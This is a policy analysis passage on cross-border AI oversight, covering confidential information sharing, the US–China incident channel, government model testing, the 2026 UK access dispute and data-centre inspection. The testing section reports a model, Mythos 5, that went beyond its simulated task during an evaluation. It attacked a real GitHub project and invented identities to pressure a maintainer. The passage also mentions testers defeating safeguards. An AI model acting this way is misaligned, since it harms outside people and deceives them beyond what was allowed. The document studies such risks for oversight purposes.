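Even a short notice of a planned run could help a competitor by revealing how much the developer is spending and when its next model might be ready. Details of the model's design would help much more. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority commits a crime, must lose the job and can go to prison for up to a year. Staff at the American testing centre could therefore send a developer's confidential file to Canada only if the developer consented or a law allowed it.

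A law that lets a regulator share confidential information with foreign regulators is called an information gateway. American securities law, for example, allows the SEC to give confidential records to a foreign regulator that promises to protect them. The SEC may also refuse to release records it received from abroad if publishing them would break the sending country's law. Otherwise, a company might use a freedom of information request to obtain a foreign regulator's records about a rival.

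Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows information sharing on narrower terms, because the Commission and the foreign regulator must first make an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. China's Data Security Law requires companies in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency, so a foreign AI regulator would probably have to go through the Chinese government.

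Regulators can also lower the risk by sending each recipient only what it needs. One possible division is below.

| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| All participating regulators | Developer's name, approximate size of the run and incident totals |
| Regulators of countries that host a site or the finished model | Exact compute, sites, dates and summaries of safety assessments |
| Named officials working on one case | Full test results, security flaws and evidence of violations |
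| No foreign regulator | Model weights and source code |

Regulators can identify a model without having its weights. The developer can send them a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. One common type has 64 characters even when the file is 2 terabytes, and the code changes if a single weight changes. If two regulators have matching codes, they can be confident that their evidence concerns the same version. A hash doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it cannot replace an inspection.

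Developers have good reason to worry about leaks from governments. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. In 2020 hackers took documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and altered copies later appeared online. A regulator could let foreign officials read the most sensitive AI files in a secure room without taking copies. If it has to send a file, it could mark each recipient's copy differently so that investigators could trace a leak.

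### Classified findings and national champions

Some of the most important test results will be classified. A finding that a model helps people build biological weapons, for example, may itself contain dangerous instructions. Intelligence agencies often handle this by writing a short version they can share more widely. An AI tester could do the same by naming the model, the type of danger, its severity and the recommended precautions, while leaving out the method. A foreign regulator would have to trust a conclusion it could not check, but it could restrict the model while it ran its own tests.

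A harder problem is that many governments want their own AI companies to beat foreign competitors. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT promotes the industry it regulates, and the American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department. A regulator in this position might withhold bad news, as the Bank of England did over BCCI. It might also pass a foreign company's plans to a domestic competitor, which is the greater worry for a developer asked to disclose its next training run.

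IOSCO's limits on use are a good starting point, but AI regulators would need to go further. An agreement could forbid them from sharing the material with industry ministries, state-owned companies or trade negotiators. It could also require them to log everyone who opens a file and to make those officials wait before joining a competitor. Criminal penalties would also help. Staff at British financial regulators can already face up to two years in prison for disclosing confidential information without permission.

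None of this would stop a government that had decided to spy on a rival. The safest protection is to share little that such a government would find valuable. Close allies can therefore share more with each other than the United States and China can, which could more realistically begin with emergency alerts.

### Early warning after a nuclear accident

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it entered into force a month later.

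The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could cross a border and matter for another country's radiological safety. The government responsible for the site or activity must then act in this order:

1. It immediately tells the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), either directly or through the agency. The alert gives the time, the exact place and the nature of the accident.
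2. It quickly supplies further details, including the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned.
3. It sends updates until the emergency ends and answers other countries' questions as far as it reasonably can.

Each government names the responsible authority and a contact point that is available day and night. The IAEA runs regular exercises to test the system. The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

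Whether a government must report an incident can depend on how the rules define one, as a case from 2017 shows. Monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government reported a release. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

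An AI convention with a similar trigger might cover an incident described in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. The United States would have to tell Australia which model was involved, what it had reached and whether the activity had stopped. But AI incidents are harder for outsiders to detect than fallout. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl without Soviet help, whereas the victim of a cyber attack may not know that an AI model was behind it, or whose model it was. An AI convention would therefore depend more on domestic laws that require developers to report incidents.

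### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have started to build their own alert system. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue and agreed on a special channel for major AI incidents, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported.

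The two presidents then met in Washington. On 25 September, the White House said the countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would hold its next exchange by November. It said they had also agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two steps a day later but used the term "AI" (both texts are in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither text defined an incident or named a contact. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

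In November, Bessent said he hoped to use the next summit, in Shenzhen, to create a direct channel for serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. People briefed on the talks told Reuters that the channel was still not operating in mid-November and that most contact was between senior officials (cited in VOA, 2026).

Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, but the United States had not published its own when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, found little new in the Chinese account apart from the action plan.

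Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The agreement also concerns military use of AI, so it would not help either government warn the other about an escaped model.

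United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November. By early December, neither government was known to have confirmed that the dialogue took place or that the incident channel had opened, so the channel is best treated as promised but unconfirmed.

| | 1986 nuclear convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | Separate statements by the two governments |
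| Trigger | A release that could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety | An AI or SI incident, with no public definition |
| Duty to report | On the state responsible for the site or activity | No public rule |
| Contents of an alert | Listed in the treaty | No public list |
| Contact | Named authority and a contact point available at all times | Mostly senior officials so far |
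| Recipients | Countries that may be affected and the IAEA | The other government |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since October 1986 | Not known to operate |

A recent case shows why the missing definition matters. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), security researchers reported in October that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged unintended web browsing during tests of other companies' models but found no evidence of deliberate targeting. If those agents had reached an American power company, Beijing would have had to decide whether this was an incident, and Washington might have suspected an attack. Beijing might also have heard about it late, because Chinese developers are afraid to reveal anything that could damage their reputation, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings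 Institution, an American think tank, told the AFP news agency.

If one government told another that an attack by AI agents was an accident, the statement alone would not be convincing, because a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. The alert would be more convincing if it included the internet addresses and accounts the agents had used, which the other government could block to see whether the activity stopped. This information would reveal little about how the model works.

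One government may also refuse to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the AI dialogue is placed inside trade talks, either side might similarly suspend it during a dispute over tariffs or chips. The November talks did go ahead days after new American chip restrictions, which is mildly encouraging. A technical contact point that stays open during political disputes would be more dependable than calls between ministers.

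Gilad Abiri points out in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, that even a channel that worked well would carry news only after something had gone wrong. Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing methods would be a step in that direction. Neither government has publicly offered to tell the other about a training run before it starts.

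## Sharing access to models for testing

Testing a model can reveal dangers before they cause an incident, but testers need access to the model, and most governments would have to ask a foreign company for it.

### What a government tester needs

In the simplest form of access, testers send the model instructions and read its answers, as customers do. This is not enough to find dangerous abilities, because a finished model refuses many harmful requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have helped. Testers therefore want a version with reduced safeguards, to see what the model can do, as well as the normal version, to see how easily users could get past the safeguards.

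Documentation from the developer helps testers interpret a model's scores. A model may do well because its training data contained the test questions, or badly because the tester did not give it the software tools it normally uses. The developer knows what was in the training data and which tools the model normally uses, but testers usually don't.

Testers also need time and computing power. Shah (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the UK AI Security Institute limited each attempt in its standard cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens, but has used up to 100 million in experiments. Recent models gain most from the larger budget. An institute with only a fortieth of the computing power might mistakenly report that a dangerous model was safe.

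Finally, the tests need secure facilities. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. This attack also failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had disabled the safeguards used in its general-release models. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A government that asks for a model without safeguards therefore needs an isolated network and staff who can stop the test immediately.

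### Testing during training and before release

Before release, testers examine a nearly finished model. They can check its safeguards and recommend a delay, but the developer may already have used the model internally for months. During training, they examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. In a 90-day run, they might test copies from days 30 and 60 and ask the developer to pause training if they found a dangerous ability.

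Results from unfinished models are harder to interpret. A checkpoint from pre-training may follow instructions poorly, so testers may have to train it further to bring out what it has learned. A low score on day 30 of training is also weak evidence of how the model will score on day 90.

A model can change quickly even after people start using it. Shah reports that the British institute retested Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its April 2026 launch. The newer checkpoint completed one simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed another, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had managed before. A foreign regulator relying on the April test would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. Test reports should therefore identify the exact version, for example with the hash codes described earlier.

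Most government testing so far has taken place shortly before release or after it. Testing during training would require developers to repeatedly show outsiders unfinished work, which reveals more about their methods and plans.

### The international network and its joint tests

Governments agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to connect their new testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods, common guidance and help for countries with less expertise. The network cannot demand a model from a developer or require one member to accept another's results.

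In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name that June. As the new name suggests, the network mostly works out how to test models. Of the four countries hosting the training run in the earlier example, Britain, Canada and Japan were members and the United Arab Emirates was not.

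The network ran three joint exercises in its first year.

| Date | Models | Tasks | Languages | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, staying faithful to a supplied text, multilingual ability | Several | Small differences in method changed the results |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Requests involving privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, plus attempts to defeat safeguards | Ten, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu | Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm |
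| July 2025 | Open and closed models acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking | English and others | Testers still lacked settled methods for agents |

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first exercise. Singapore led the second, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. They used a language model to grade the answers and had people check its grades. The model's grades did not always match the human ones, and the institutes concluded that they needed clearer grading instructions and translations that fit the local culture. A literal translation of a request for help with fraud, for example, may mention a payment method that nobody in the country uses.

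Singapore and Britain each led part of the third exercise. The participants focused on problems with testing methods rather than on ranking the models, because agents are harder to test than chatbots. An agent may attempt something harmful and fail only because a simulated website is broken, and the tester has to decide whether that counts as safe behaviour.

The United States is not among the named participants in the second and third exercises, although American companies make most of the leading models. The first two exercises gave the institutes practice in working together, but they used models whose weights anyone could download, so they did not test whether a developer would give ten governments an unreleased model.

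### Whether one country can rely on another's results

Outside these exercises, the American and British institutes published clearly conflicting results in December 2024 from tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best comparison model solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. At the "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

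The American institute found o1 ten percentage points ahead of the comparison model at hacking, and the British institute found it ten points behind. Both results could be correct, because the institutes set different tasks. But if a Canadian regulator had received only one of the reports, its view of which model was more dangerous would have depended on which report it received.

Chance also causes differences. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on "Cooling Tower" was 30%. A second institute that made ten attempts with the same version and settings would see at most one success about 15% of the time. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. A hundred attempts would narrow the range to about 22–40%, but would cost ten times as much.

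A month before the o1 report, the same two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both got past its safeguards in most cases. A foreign regulator can repeat a successful attack if the tester shares the method. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have had too little time, skill or computing power. Regulators could reasonably act at once on a partner's finding that a model is dangerous, but they should check a finding that it is safe before relying on it.

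### The 2026 dispute over British access

Britain's testing depends on the consent of companies. Technology secretary Peter Kyle said in February 2025 that the work was rooted in partnerships with leading developers (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). For a while these partnerships gave Britain better access to models than most of its neighbours had. In April 2026 its institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview while other European authorities struggled to learn about the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and that only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, though it could not test the model.

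In June, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for national security reasons, and Anthropic suspended access. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month, but Kumari notes that Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the British institute access. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's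 GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Politico's sources were an unnamed senior official and another person familiar with the matter. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that it was still working closely with Washington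 and the companies.

It is less certain that the request caused the gap in testing Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Mint says only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. This is consistent with the government having influenced the decision, but does not prove that it did.

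The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The next day Narayan said Britain had been working with the US government and developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

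Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement does not show that the institute had received the models in dispute. No official is known to have said that the institute later tested Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, close to half the length of a 90-day training run.

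### What access without a legal right is worth

The British institute's skilled staff, large budget and three-year record of useful tests did not protect its access. The White House needed only to make a request that American companies had good reasons not to refuse, without a new law or a formal order. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology must be “clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome”, according to NDTV Profit.

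The US government's stated reason had some merit, because a model that can find security flaws is risky to share before its home government has fixed its own systems. But an American review with no deadline lets one government decide when its allies learn about a danger to them. A better agreement would give the home government a short head start, perhaps 14 days. Partners could then begin their own tests unless the home government gave written reasons for a longer delay.

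Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would give the institute a legal right to test most commercial models, but not a model like Mythos 5.1 that the developer offers only to American organisations. If an American export control barred a developer from sharing a model that British law required it to submit, the developer would have to break one of the laws or stay out of Britain. Britain therefore needs both a domestic law and an agreement with the United States.

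On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham offered foreign governments the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That could help countries that cannot afford their own testers, but if they all relied on Britain, a single request from Washington could cut them all off. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that overlapping bodies make international governance more resilient, because others can carry on when one fails. This works for testing only if each institute obtains its access to models separately.

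### How countries came to accept foreign chemical tests

Chemical regulators have relied on each other's tests for more than forty years. They began by dealing with unreliable laboratories. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had falsified safety studies of drugs and pesticides. The Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules on how laboratories must plan, run and record their studies.

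The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, built on those rules. Its 1981 decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data binds members to accept a safety test from another member if the laboratory followed the agreed methods and practices. The system has four parts:

1. **Common methods.** Published guidelines describe how to perform each test, such as which animals to use, what doses to give and what to measure.
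2. **Good laboratory practice.** The laboratory writes a plan before the study, names one person responsible for it, keeps the raw data and has separate staff check the work.
3. **National monitoring.** A government authority inspects laboratories and audits their studies. Inspectors from other countries evaluate that authority about once every ten years.
4. **A duty to accept.** A regulator cannot demand a repeat just because the test took place abroad.

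Countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, can join on the same terms. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and companies about €309 million a year, roughly twice its 2010 estimate. The OECD runs the system, and its figure depends on assumptions about how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated. Still, the saving is plausible because a full set of tests for a new pesticide costs millions.

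Members must accept the data but can still draw their own conclusions. The EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2018, while the United States continued to allow them. This makes the system easier to join, since governments keep control over what they permit. Monitoring does not guarantee honest work, however. In 2019 former employees of a German laboratory that had passed its inspections accused it of altering results.

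### What AI testing lacks

| Condition | Chemicals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Common methods | Published guideline for each test | Joint exercises and some shared software, but no agreed test for most dangers |
| Same sample everywhere | Substance of known composition and purity | Versions change often; results depend on tools, settings and safeguards |
| Laboratory practice | Binding rules on plans, records and checks | Each institute sets its own |
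| National monitoring | Government inspections, which foreign inspectors review | No outside authority inspects the institutes' work |
| Duty to accept | Binding on members | None |

The institutes have made the most progress on shared software. Several use Inspect, the British institute's free testing program, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri think could become an industry standard. Inspect makes tests easier to repeat, but institutes that use it can still choose different tasks, token limits and graders. Before the next G20 meeting in Miami, the British institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

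If AI testers published all their tests, as the OECD publishes its guidelines for testing chemicals, developers could train models on the questions, sometimes by accident. Testers therefore keep some tasks secret, but then foreign regulators cannot check the method. The institutes could exchange secret tasks among themselves and let each one run a sample of the others' tests.

AI testing methods also go out of date faster. Shah reports the British institute's estimate that cyber capabilities have been doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. At the newer rate, they would grow nearly sixfold in a year, while the OECD often takes several years to agree on a guideline. It would be better to begin with the parts of laboratory practice that do not depend on particular tasks. Every test report could give the model's hash, the safeguards in place, the tools, the token limit,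 the number of attempts and the grading method, and the institute could keep the full logs for its partners to examine.

With such records, partners could accept each other's raw results before they agreed on what level of danger was too high. Requiring them to accept each other's findings that a model is safe would be premature. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the British institute had written to Burnham that there was “no reliable evidence” that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

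### Evaluators inside the company

Governments could also share an evaluator who works inside the developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such embedded evaluators in September 2026 and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluator would have an employee's access while the company developed a model and could check whether the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express.

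An embedded evaluator could test the exact checkpoint the developer is training, read the developer's documents and watch for changes between tests. The model would not have to leave the developer's premises, and five governments could read one report instead of asking for five separate tests.

But an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill is no more secure than the British institute was. The company could end the arrangement or forbid the evaluator from sharing findings with foreign governments. The US government could also restrict the role to Americans, much as its June export controls kept foreign users from accessing Anthropic's models. Partner governments would then have to trust a report that their own staff could not check.

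Evaluators who work inside a company may not see everything either. Dozens of American bank examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when trades by its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted information about those trades from its reports to its supervisor.

Embedded evaluators would be useful across borders only if a contract or law let them report directly to every participating government and their pay did not depend on the developer. They should also move to another company every few years so that they do not become too friendly with the people they check. Even then, governments should occasionally have another institute repeat the most important tests, especially those that found nothing wrong.

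## Inspecting developers and data centres across borders

An evaluator can test only the models that a developer provides. To find out whether the developer trained other models, or used more compute than it declared, inspectors have to visit the data centre, count the chips and compare the records with what the machines did. Foreign inspectors need the host country's consent to do this.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance. Governments could use five of them, including satellite images and customs records, with little or no cooperation from the country they suspect. Two depend on specially designed chips. The other three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

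### From declaration to finding

Governments do not yet routinely inspect AI data centres to check on training runs. The procedure described here combines researchers' proposals with existing practices in auditing and arms control. Suppose Canada inspects its site from the earlier four-country example, where 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform a quarter of a 90-day run.

The data centre operator first registers each chip's serial number, owner and location with the Canadian regulator, and updates the register when a chip arrives, leaves or changes owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up such a register in less than a year. The developer declares each large job, including the model, the dates, the number of chips and the expected compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system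 in which the cloud company, before giving a developer access to its machines, would confirm that the developer had notified a government.

The inspectors then choose what to examine, without advice from the company or its government. They might pick some sites because the figures look odd and others at random, so no operator can count on being left out. They should give little advance notice, and the notice should require the operator to preserve its logs and checkpoints, because digital records are easy to delete.

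At the site, the inspectors compare the chips with the register. Operators usually put eight H100s in a server, so this site has 3,125 servers. If 1% of them were missing or contained the wrong chips, a random check of 300 servers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only three servers were wrong, the inspectors would have to check nearly 2,000 for the same chance. They can also check the electricity meter. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so this site should draw about 33. A much higher reading could mean undeclared chips, although a mixture of old and new chips makes the comparison less reliable.

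Inspectors can check how chips were used, which a chip count alone does not show, by adding up chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available. This site has 54 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 13% of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for at least 87% of the site's chip-hours.

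A developer that spread the hidden run over all four sites would need only 3.2% of each site's time. Four regulators that each tolerated a 5% gap in the records would miss it, so they need to combine their figures before any of them clears its site.

The developer could also falsify the records. To test them, inspectors can pick a stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeat it with the same data and settings, and see whether they get the same result. Repeating 1% of a run that cost $500 million in computing would cost about $5 million, so inspectors would probably repeat only a few short stretches.

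Inspectors should interview engineers without their managers present, put the same questions to several people and compare the answers with the logs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to introduce. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.

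The developer will want to protect its code, and the data centre may have other customers with secrets to protect. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together, where inspectors could repeat parts of a training run. It also points to confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run a program they have both approved without showing each other their data. The board warns that this protection may not withstand every attack by a state.

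Finally, the inspectors send the developer a draft report, correct any factual errors and issue a finding. They should be allowed to find the evidence inconclusive, or they will feel pressure to clear a site they could not properly check. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the regulator can treat that as a violation in itself, an approach that Baker and colleagues compare with nuclear non-proliferation. The developer could appeal to a Canadian court, since the inspectors used powers under Canadian law, but it should have to keep its records until the appeal ends.

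### Three ways to organise an inspection

| Arrangement | Source of the power to enter | Main advantage | Main weakness | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The national regulator inspects alone | Host country's law | Quick to start, and no foreign official sees trade secrets | Other governments have to trust its report | National inspection of chemical testing laboratories |
| Foreign officials join | Host country's law and an agreement with the visitors' government | Foreign officials see the evidence themselves | The host can delay or limit the visit | American audit inspections in Hong Kong |
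| An international inspectorate enters | A treaty, usually with national laws to carry it out | The same rules apply to every member | Slow to negotiate, and the host can still refuse entry in practice | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections |

Inspections by a national regulator alone may be enough among close allies, but the regulator has a reason to go easy on a data centre that brings investment. Foreign officials joining the inspections would make such leniency harder to hide. In the four-country example, each host could lead the inspection of its own site, with one official from each of the other three hosts on the team. The same people would then see all four sites and could spot any mismatch between them.

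Rivals such as the United States and China would probably want either reciprocal visits or an international team, since neither would trust the other to report on its own companies. The four hosts could begin joint inspections much sooner, once each had passed a law letting its regulator enter data centres and bring foreign officials.

### How American audit inspectors gained access to Chinese firms

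American officials tried for more than a decade to inspect Chinese audit firms, which check whether companies' published accounts are reliable. In 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, American and foreign, that audit companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB now inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

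China would not give the PCAOB full access. The Accountant explained that Chinese law required companies to keep records of their Chinese operations in China, and that secrecy laws limited foreign access to auditors' papers. By 2021 the PCAOB had never fully inspected an audit firm based in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*. The danger to investors had become clear in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales.

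Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the SEC to ban American trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was blocking it from inspecting the company's auditor. About 200 Chinese companies faced a ban, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. In March 2022, Chinese companies listed on the three largest American exchanges were worth $1.4 trillion, according to Mondaq.

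The PCAOB made its first finding against China in 2021. On 26 August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The text was not public, as the law firm Davis Polk noted, but the PCAOB announced three tests for complete access:

1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
2. Its staff see complete audit papers, with nothing blacked out, and can keep what they need.
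3. They can interview everyone who worked on the audits.

China's securities regulator emphasised that the PCAOB would receive the papers through Chinese authorities and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. The two accounts are compatible, since Chinese officials could arrange and attend an interview without choosing the questions. But witnesses may well speak less freely in front of officials from their own government.

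The PCAOB tested the deal before relying on it. Between September and November 2022, more than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately picked types of audits that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits and added three, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day.

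PCAOB staff read thousands of pages and asked for documents to be transferred twice, halfway through and at the end, to check that China would let them leave the country. They also took testimony from witnesses they had named in August. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that Chinese authorities met every request on time. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding against China.

The PCAOB (2023) reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In these seven audits, the inspectors believed that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The PCAOB said it had seen similar results in first inspections elsewhere. Eight audits, picked partly for their risk, are too few to judge Chinese auditing as a whole. Gensler, then the SEC's chair, stressed that the December decision was about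 access, not audit quality.

The inspections have continued. Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two in late 2022. A second team went to Hong Kong in mid-2023 to review the audits of about a dozen companies, according to unnamed sources cited in the Taipei Times (2023). That November, the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm over audits that included Luckin's, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). It issued reports on a mainland firm in December 2025 and on KPMG in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its chairman visited mainland China and Hong Kong in October 2026.

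The trading ban gave the PCAOB leverage only over companies that wanted to stay on American exchanges. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer with little interest in foreign customers could avoid foreign inspectors in the same way.

The limits of an inspector's authority are also still in dispute. *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority* (Perera, 2026) describes a lawsuit by three accountants in Southeast Asia who object to flying to Washington at their own expense to meet the PCAOB's demands. An AI agreement should specify where interviews take place and who pays for travel.

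AI inspectors would also have to work much faster than the PCAOB did. Its fieldwork took nine weeks, which is 70% of a 90-day training run, and it published its reports six months after the fieldwork ended. But AI regulators could copy its approach of defining full access precisely and then testing whether inspectors get it in the most sensitive cases.

### Nuclear declarations and material accounting

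The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. A country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material, and each site keeps accounts of what it holds. From time to time the operator measures everything, and inspectors check the result with this sum:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

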